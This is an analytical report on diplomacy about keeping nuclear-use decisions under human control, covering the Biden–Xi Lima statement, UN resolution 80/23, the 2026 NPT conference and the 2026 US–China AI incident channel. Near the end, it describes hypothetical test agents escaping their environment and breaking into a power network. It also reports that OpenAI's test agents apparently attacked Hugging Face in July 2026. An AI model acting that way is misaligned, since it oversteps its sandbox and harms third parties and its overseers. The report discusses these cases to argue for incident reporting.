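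Doubts about declarations are strongest in the West, partly because of Russian behaviour. In a 2025 report to NPT members, the UK government condemned Moscow's "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" over Ukraine and complained that other nuclear-weapon states revealed too little about their programmes. Russia had endorsed the January 2022 statement just before the war, so another joint declaration might not reassure anyone. Shah thinks the five need to make a habit of communicating to back up their principles. Countryman would stop making a joint text the main goal of each meeting, because drafting it takes time away from understanding the other side.

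These doubts can't fully explain why there is no statement on AI, because Washington asked for one. Its interest may have declined since then. At the 2026 NPT conference, which ended without an agreed outcome, the Trump administration said it had proposed multilateral talks on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing". Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, found the offer vague. AI is not among the quoted topics, though it could fit under risk reduction.

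### Five governments out of nine

The P5 process is a reasonable place to start on a short statement about human control. It includes the countries with the largest arsenals, and its officials already discuss accidental war. Shah proposes a working group on AI and wants governments to include technologists in their delegations. The five states' experience with the glossary could also help. They could write down what each means by "human control" and where they disagree, without first settling on a common rule. But the first glossary took four years, and AI systems would change a great deal in that time.

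The P5 process is poorly suited to a more ambitious agreement. Shah points out that its founders designed it for consultation, and it may not be able to support the wider strategic talks among the five that the Trump administration hopes for. Because the process works by consensus, any of the five governments could also easily stop work on AI during an unrelated dispute.

The P5 process excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. The omission of India and Pakistan is particularly serious because they are neighbours and their leaders would have very little time to judge a missile warning. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon states to adopt the same rule. The Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement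 from Israel or North Korea.

The P5 are unlikely to invite India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as equals. That would give their arsenals recognition they do not have under the NPT, and China, in its 2026 paper, calls on states outside the treaty to join it without nuclear weapons. A P5 statement could still be useful to the four, since any of them could adopt its wording without joining the process. States would need another forum to discuss how India's or Pakistan's warning systems work.

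## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents signed nothing, but each government published the statement in its own readout, or official summary, of the meeting. China had suspended arms-control talks with the United States four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the two sides had not held a session for a year.

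### How the two sets of talks diverged

China suspended the arms-control talks soon after they began. Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, met Mallory Stewart in Washington on 6 November 2023. It was the first such meeting in nearly five years, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023). The State Department pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risk. The Americans proposed launch notices, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid dangerous encounters in space.

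China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) mentions the NPT, the P5 process, export controls, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and outer space. It does not mention China's own arsenal, the main American concern. A senior American official told Reuters the next day that Washington had learned nothing new about the Chinese build-up. Neither government reported AI as a topic.

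Nine days later Biden hosted Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco. Shortly before the summit, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, cited two sources as saying that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. The presidents announced no such pledge and agreed only to start government talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) presents the talks as a way to address the risks of advanced systems. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a brief from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the agreement without mentioning risk.

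The newspaper was wrong about the result but probably right that the subject was under discussion. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reports that Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, said before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command. In the same article, Bonnie Jenkins explained, two days before Woodside, that her government had dropped the nuclear clause from its Political Declaration on military AI so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for other states. American officials were therefore taking the promise out of a text meant for dozens of countries while showing interest in some version of it from China.

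The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists other American participants from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese participants from the foreign ministry, a Communist Party foreign affairs office and several agencies for technology, industry and planning. It lists no one from either country's defence ministry. The Chinese chair, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

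Breaking Defense reported that American officials would not say beforehand whether the delegations would discuss nuclear command. Afterwards both sides described the talks as constructive, though PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the Americans had raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese had objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Geopolitechs judged that the meeting had produced very limited consensus and no agreement.

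The day after the AI officials met, Jenkins told senators that China had declined a second arms-control meeting. Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said in June that Beijing was reluctant to hold any discussion that might suggest it was ready to limit its arsenal. He thought China might be willing to discuss other nuclear issues, including AI in command and control, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

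China announced the suspension in July and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan, much as Russia had linked arms control to Ukraine. Washington was unlikely to stop the sales, which a 1979 US law provides for. But the suspension probably changed little in practice, because China had already been refusing another meeting for at least two months. Campbell's explanation, that China did not want to discuss its build-up, fits its record from the start. China may have been genuinely angry about Taiwan and also found the sales a convenient reason to avoid an unwelcome subject.

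### The negotiation, from the American side

Chris McGuire, a former US official, suggested a unilateral American promise in 2021, after the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk that the United States then worked "for a couple of years" to get a similar statement from China. McGuire said that getting Chinese commitments was part of the plan, and he considered the result rare because Beijing seldom says anything about nuclear policy.

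Vaddi said that in arms-control diplomacy with China, it counts as a win "when you get the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting", but he would not call the shared sentence an agreement. Sullivan had told reporters in Lima that it would be "stated as an agreement" in the American readout, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The readout used the weaker verb "affirmed".

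No Chinese negotiator seems to have explained publicly why Beijing declined the sentence in 2023 and accepted it a year later. When reporters asked Sullivan, he told them to ask the Chinese. The closest substitute is an explanation of Beijing's general approach by Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. He told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules for military AI, and that it often refused to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considered the word political and too vague. The history of the negotiation is therefore mostly the American version, told by people with some interest in its success.

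### What each government published

The American readout and the two Chinese versions differ in what they include about AI and nuclear weapons. The American text is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Xinhua reporters Han and Yang published the Chinese-language version. The newsletter Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reprints the Chinese foreign ministry's English version beside the American readout.

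| Subject | American readout | Chinese original | China's English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks | "Candid and constructive" dialogue on AI | The same, but on AI *governance* | The same, on AI |
| AI risks and safety | Leaders affirm the need to address risks and improve safety | Absent | Absent |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |
| Human control of nuclear use | Separate sentence; leaders "affirmed" the need | Last clause of the sentence on AI governance | Separate sentence; leaders "stressed" the need |
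| Military AI in general | Leaders stress careful, "prudent and responsible" development | Absent | Absent |
| Arms-control talks | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Chinese account left out two points that the American one included. China had already played down the risks of AI in its account of Woodside, perhaps because the United States cites security risks to justify its controls on chip exports. Xi complained about those controls in Lima with the phrase "small yard, high fences", a reference to Sullivan's slogan for them. By leaving out the risks, China could endorse cooperation on AI without appearing to accept the American argument for restricting it.

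The Chinese readout's omission of the sentence on military AI is more surprising, because the sentence only calls for prudence. Zhao's explanation may apply here, since the American text contains the word "responsible". But the Chinese readout uses that word about managing competition between the two countries, so if the word was the obstacle, China was objecting to its use as a standard for weapons. Beijing may also have wanted to avoid saying anything about conventional military AI, since the sentence could have become a basis for later demands in that area.

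The Chinese wording of the nuclear clause is slightly ambiguous. It could mean that humans should control each decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should uphold an existing decision to keep such use under human control. China's English version has the same meaning as the American text, so Beijing presumably intended that meaning. *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's copy of Xinhua's long English report, also has the standard wording.

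Neither English readout mentions AI in the nuclear sentence. The Chinese original connects the two, since the nuclear clause is part of the sentence on AI governance, but it does not name AI as the alternative to human control. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) adds that contrast, reporting that the leaders wanted human control "instead of AI". The Reuters headline, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024), makes a similar addition. The statement also does not define what counts as a "decision to use" nuclear weapons.

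### Why the freeze did not stop it

The simplest explanation for why China agreed to the sentence during the freeze is that it gave up nothing by doing so. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, had predicted in 2023 that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". He thought human control of nuclear weapons was the easiest candidate because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre called it "a low bar to clear" (Keaten 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Sullivan told reporters that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

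The narrow wording meant that Washington also gave up little by agreeing to the sentence. McGuire considers it "profoundly wrong" to read the American position as "no AI in NC3". He thinks that AI has to be used throughout the system, including in early warning, and that the restriction applies to the president's decision. China could likewise make the promise without revealing how many missiles it had or changing any known programme.

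If the promise had required China to give up nothing, it should not have taken two years to obtain. China had not made it at Woodside, when the arms-control talks were active and the presidents wanted a successful summit. It presumably saw some disadvantage in endorsing an American idea on a subject it rarely discusses. China gave up little by agreeing, which explains why the sentence was possible but not why China accepted it in November 2024.

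There is better evidence that Beijing treated the sentence as an AI matter. In the Chinese original, the clause on nuclear weapons is part of a longer sentence, after references to AI governance, UN resolutions on AI and making AI beneficial to all. Xinhua also put AI cooperation in its headline. China had suspended arms control talks over Taiwan but had not suspended talks on AI. By placing the clause under AI, it could accept a nuclear principle without appearing to resume the arms control talks.

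In the White House transcript, Sullivan called the sentence an important step on both AI safety and nuclear risk reduction. When a reporter asked whether he meant arms control, he distinguished arms control from risk reduction. This distinction let him claim nuclear progress without suggesting that China had agreed to discuss its arsenal.

The AI label does not prove that the AI delegations negotiated the sentence. Neither government reported discussing it in Geneva, and no second round of those talks is publicly known. The label also would not necessarily have excluded China's arms-control officials. AI is now a formal responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from September 2026. The division of work may have been different in 2024.

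The presidents may also have bypassed their arms-control officials. BenarNews' *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks* (2023) reported that a senior White House official had said before Woodside that lower-level diplomacy with China was often fruitless because Xi had concentrated so much power in himself. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in January 2026 that, during a crisis, nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response. The record of 2024 fits this description, since Jenkins's proposals received no substantive answer while a sentence prepared for Xi himself was accepted.

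Arms-control officials were involved on the American side. Vaddi, who held the arms-control post at the White House, describes the sentence as something his government had worked on for years. The two governments bypassed the suspended meeting between Stewart's and Sun's departments. They may instead have used the regular contacts between their national security teams, which both readouts praise, but no public document shows how the sentence was drafted. It is unknown whether Sun's department approved the Chinese text.

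The most convincing explanation is that China agreed because of both the AI label and the summit. Labeling the statement as an AI matter let Beijing agree without reversing its suspension of nuclear talks, and the summit brought the question to Xi, the one person who could settle it. He could agree easily because the statement required little of China. In this case, AI gave the two countries a way to address nuclear weapons while nuclear diplomacy was closed, which is almost the reverse of the hope that nuclear talks will lead to talks about AI.

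The timing may also help explain why China made the promise when it did, though this is speculation. Donald Trump had won the presidential election 11 days earlier, and Biden had about nine weeks left in office. China spoke of a smooth transition in relations in its readout, so it had reason to leave a few successes on record for the next administration. Biden was also no longer in a position to ask for much more.

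### After Lima

Sullivan wanted the statement to be a beginning, saying "you need to start somewhere" with basic principles. He warned that it would be dangerous in the long term if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing about either nuclear weapons or AI. But he did not predict further steps, and he said the Biden administration had no assurance that Trump would carry the statement forward.

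The two governments are not publicly known to have taken any formal follow-up step in the remaining nine weeks of Biden's term, such as holding another round of AI or arms-control talks, defining the terms of the sentence or giving it to a working group. The Woodside readout had listed arms control among the subjects for continued consultations, but the Lima readout contained no such instruction. The policy on AI and launch orders in the December 2024 US defence act was a domestic measure and did not depend on China.

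Since then each government has repeated the general idea separately. In his March 2025 testimony, General Cotton described American practice but did not renew a commitment to Beijing. China included human control of weapons in its November 2025 white paper. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and that weapons should remain under human control. His wording covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer than the Lima sentence because he did not specify which decision a person must make.

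According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, wrote in February 2026 that the Lima principle was an important point of convergence between the United States and China, even as both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The term "nuclear-related" could cover many systems, including satellites and submarine detection. Her finding fits Shanahan's September 2025 assessment that the use of AI in systems adjacent to NC3 was "all but certain".

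Saalman's finding is consistent with both governments keeping their word. China could use AI to sort radar data, and the United States could use it to draft options for the president, while both leave the decision to a person. But the Lima sentence does little to correct mistaken fears about a rival's automation, because neither side learns from it where the other uses AI or how much the other's leaders rely on it. Scharre and Depp, who had called for a Chinese commitment before Lima, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that much work remained.

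Experts in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue that began in 2019 have started on that work. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals from the dialogue. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, which is close to the Lima sentence, and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems. Both proposals would extend human control to attacks that could cause a nuclear crisis before any leader considered a launch. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

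## The UN resolution of 2025 and the 2026 NPT conference

In October 2025 Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to demand human control over every nuclear command system. Biden and Xi had spoken only for their own countries, and the P5 had no joint text. The Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Five months later, supporters tried to add similar language to the NPT review conference's final document, which required consensus.

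### The text of resolution 80/23

Mexico submitted the draft resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states joined as sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, according to the UN library's record of the draft (2025). Mexico's foreign ministry worried that AI could make accidental detonations more likely, or lead to decisions that no human had authorised. It said the Assembly had never before approved a resolution on the subject, according to SinEmbargo's *La ONU respalda iniciativa de México* (2025).

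The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, where the Assembly sets out what it wants done:

1. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines affirming this control and putting it into practice, if they have not already done so. The policies should also rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States should voluntarily report on these measures to relevant forums, "without prejudice to national security".
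3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands", and the Assembly did not define control or oversight. Switzerland voted for it but complained that the text neglected what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular and was too vague about next steps.

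The resolution's first three paragraphs apply only "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, so states could support human control without accepting the weapons themselves. Zimbabwe told the Assembly's disarmament committee that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use". The American declaration of 2023 had probably lost its nuclear clause over the objection that supporting human control implied accepting the weapons.

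Egypt thought Mexico had conceded too much to win broader support. It regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Both statements are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament, approved the draft in late October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The eight opponents were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The Central African Republic joined them in the December vote.

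*Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) is a French diplomat's statement on behalf of the three Western nuclear powers, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their objection to the AI resolution and those of Russia, China and Pakistan. India's reasons are in the committee transcript.

| State | Vote on 1 December 2025 | Stated reason |
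|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same joint explanation |
| France | Against | Same joint explanation |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the issue first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | The subject needs more discussion, AI could improve NC3, and states should not stigmatise a whole technology |
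| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how states run and disclose their systems |
| Israel | Against | None known; its delegate explained votes on two other texts on 3 November, but not this one |
| North Korea | Against | None known |

The vote only partly followed the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. Three of the nine states that voted against the resolution have no nuclear weapons, and Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained. Japan praised Mexico's efforts but wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities.

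On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. The broader resolution also asked for less, mainly informal talks in Geneva, which probably explains part of the 49-vote difference in support between the two resolutions. Still, several governments that were willing to discuss military AI would not support a text about their nuclear command systems.

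### Holding the policy and opposing the text

In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the Biden–Xi statement and of the 2022 promise of human control, which it attributes to France and Britain. The United States, France and Britain voted against a text that cited their own promises, though there are several ways to reconcile the two positions.

The resolution covers more than the decision to launch. If American software discarded false missile tracks before an operator saw them, the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as the Biden–Xi statement requires. But it is unclear whether humans would have "control and oversight" of the warning system, because the resolution does not define those words. A government that wants AI in early warning could therefore oppose the text even if it would never automate a launch. This argument is weaker for the Western powers, because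 their 2022 promise already covers actions critical to informing a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Western complaint that the resolution neglects AI's benefits has some basis. The Assembly mentions opportunities from AI only for disarmament, such as better verification. It does not mention that AI might detect a faulty sensor or give a leader more time to decide. But this lack of balance is a weak explanation for voting against the resolution. Switzerland also wanted more about how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war, yet it voted in favour, and India and Japan abstained over similar concerns.

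Secrecy may also have been a factor, since British ministers refuse to discuss how nuclear command and control works and the resolution calls for published policies that put human control into practice. However, reporting to other forums would be voluntary, and the national-security exception would have let Britain keep the details secret.

RSIS thinks the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This is the most convincing explanation for the votes against it. A government can decide what its own pledge means and when it no longer applies, but if the Assembly makes the demand, more than a hundred other governments can claim a right to judge whether it complies.

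Russia's argument that the nuclear-weapon states should talk first fits this explanation, although the P5 had shown no sign of discussing AI in depth. The Trump administration also objected to UN rules on AI more generally, saying the broader resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024.

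### The autumn 2026 session

India returned to the subject in the First Committee on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, said AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". He added that India believes humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, News India Times (2026) reported.

India had said much the same when explaining its abstention a year earlier, so Tewari's statement does not show that India has moved closer to the resolution. His sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform that decision. Tewari also said India was ready to turn its policy of no first use into a multilateral legal commitment, an offer closer to China's main proposal in the P5.

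The wider debate on military AI repeated familiar divisions. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

There is no public record of a vote on a second resolution about AI in NC3 by early November. The committee did adopt Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament, by 150 votes to 7 with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said in November that his country was still promoting its initiative to keep decisions on weapons of mass destruction in human hands (La Razón, 2026).

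### AI in the NPT drafts

The NPT conference met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, released Draft Zero, a first draft of the final document, on 6 May. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that delegates at the 2022 conference had waited until the final week for a comparable text.

In Draft Zero, Viet called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times and included measures to reduce the risks from emerging technologies, such as interference in command and control. Many states supported the language on human control. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, some thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Others wanted it to explicitly require nuclear-weapon states to keep decisions on nuclear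 use under effective human control.

The proposals had unusually broad support. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of human control over NC3. Cambodia stressed that no state could let an automated system decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

Viet strengthened the text in response. His 13 May revision referred to risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. He circulated another version on 17 May and asked delegates to go through it paragraph by paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). This version called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for steps to reduce risks from AI.

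Four days later, with one day left, Viet cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, and the shorter version no longer included the language on human control. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that only a general reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" remained, as one topic in a longer list. The mention of benefits happened to address a complaint that the Western powers and India had made about Mexico's resolution.

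Viet also weakened the surrounding section on risk reduction. The 17 May draft had urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, including the lowest feasible alert levels. The new version only called on them to "explore voluntary measures" and added that no measure suited everyone, which was close to the position in China's 2025 white paper.

### Why the conference failed

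The final dispute was about Iran. In the last draft, of 22 May, Viet included a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected that Viet had removed earlier language about American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

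Viet decided not to put the document to the conference. He said he had already seen that there was no consensus, so no single state had blocked it. He called the sentence on Iran a very important reason but acknowledged difficulties in other parts of the text. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. A dispute over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction had prevented agreement in 2015, and Russia had objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

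AI was in dispute before the conference failed, though it did not cause the failure. According to Sethi and Samudra, Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, and InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Under the consensus rule, Russia's objection could have been enough to block that language, but other governments may also have objected in the final negotiations, which were closed.

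The NPT's members would probably have adopted a final document in 2026 if Washington and Tehran had settled their dispute in time. The American delegation said it had been ready to accept the final draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The draft contained no commitment to human control, so AI diplomacy lost only a vague reference to discussing emerging technologies when the conference collapsed.

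Sethi and Samudra think the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question of human responsibility for nuclear use open as a bargaining chip. The evidence for this is weak. Only Russia's objection is on record, and there is no known negotiation in which a state could trade the point. Viet was also removing many other contested passages, including those on New START and, in the last draft, on North Korea.

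A simpler explanation is that Russia was willing to describe its own practice, as it did to NPT members that year, but not to accept a rule. It may also have wanted to avoid questions about Perimeter, though there is no direct evidence.

### Did the nuclear setting bury AI?

The NPT conference is the better evidence for the claim that nuclear forums let other issues crowd out AI. Language on AI that many governments supported lasted 15 days, and the next review conference is not until 2031. AI competed for attention with two wars, Iran's nuclear programme and decades of resentment over disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (October 2026) concluded that the conference had failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

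The consensus rule was probably a bigger obstacle than the nuclear setting. The same idea passed easily in the General Assembly, where it needed only a majority, but none of the governments whose conduct it was meant to influence voted for it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian research institute ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step, still limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

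One argument for these forums is that they at least gave non-nuclear states a say. A nuclear war would harm those states too, but they have no seat in the P5 process or in talks between Washington and Beijing. RSIS values the resolution as a way to develop norms and confidence-building measures gradually. There is already modest evidence that the resolution is useful, since the vote led India and Pakistan to explain publicly what they thought was wrong with the text. Mexico could draw on their objections if it drafts another resolution.

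Governments without nuclear weapons also have a say at the summits on responsible military AI, and the document from the 2024 Seoul summit included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. These summits and the annual General Assembly session are more useful for keeping the subject under discussion than an NPT conference held every five years. But neither can make a nuclear-armed state explain what its software does, and the 2025 votes give little reason to expect one to do so voluntarily.

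## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

While governments at the UN argued over AI in nuclear command, the United States and China arranged separate talks on AI, mostly through their trade officials. Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. He and Donald Trump agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither agreement limits what either country may build, and War on the Rocks describes both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

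### From the trade talks to the summit

After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). By July, sources expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo, a partner at an advisory firm, thought the talks would begin by defining basic terms such as "frontier model". They would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026).

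Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line". He also wanted them to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

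### The two official texts

After the summit, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet's main points. China published its own list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
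|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Absent |
| Human control, in the item on AI | Absent | Absent |
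| Nuclear arms control | Trump "advocated for" talks among the US, Russia and China | Absent |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson did not adopt the term but said, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, that Beijing respected the American wording and that the two sides could keep looking for consensus. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which would exclude today's software. Washington now uses the term for AI in general, so the difference in wording probably has little practical effect.

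Both governments also promised a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The term here covers the whole relationship, including trade, and is not evidence that China had resumed nuclear talks. China left Trump's appeal for three-way arms control out of its list, which is consistent with its long refusal to join such negotiations.

China reported one military step, an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua lists this separately from the AI channel, and it is unclear whether officials would use the AI channel or the military one if military software caused a crisis.

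### What the incident channel could do

Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. After the summit, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to report or what each side would disclose. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covered a stolen model, a market crash or an intrusion that used AI, and who the contacts on each side would be.

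Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, and some leave the test environment and break into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers but can't tell whether it is an accident or the start of an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a similar case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November, and wrote that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other. With a working channel between the two governments, an American official could explain what had happened and pass on the technical details China needed to shut the agents out.

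That message would protect the sender, as a missile-launch notice does. If China had to ask first, it might get a denial, as Washington did in October 2016. The channel will therefore probably work better for volunteered warnings than for inquiries.

The sender also has to know what happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's August report on the incident. A government that relies on a private company for this information may not learn of an incident until after its rival has responded.

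Bessent described the American plans more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The channel would carry alerts about serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

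Exchanging test methods may be easier than exchanging results. If American officials explained how they test whether a model can break into a network, China could learn to run a similar test. Also revealing which models succeeded, and how, might give China a guide to attacking networks.

The dispute over computer chips also puts the dialogue at risk. In August, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* listed chip export controls, open-source models and Chinese access to American models among the issues the two sides needed to address. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips remotely. China objected and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead.

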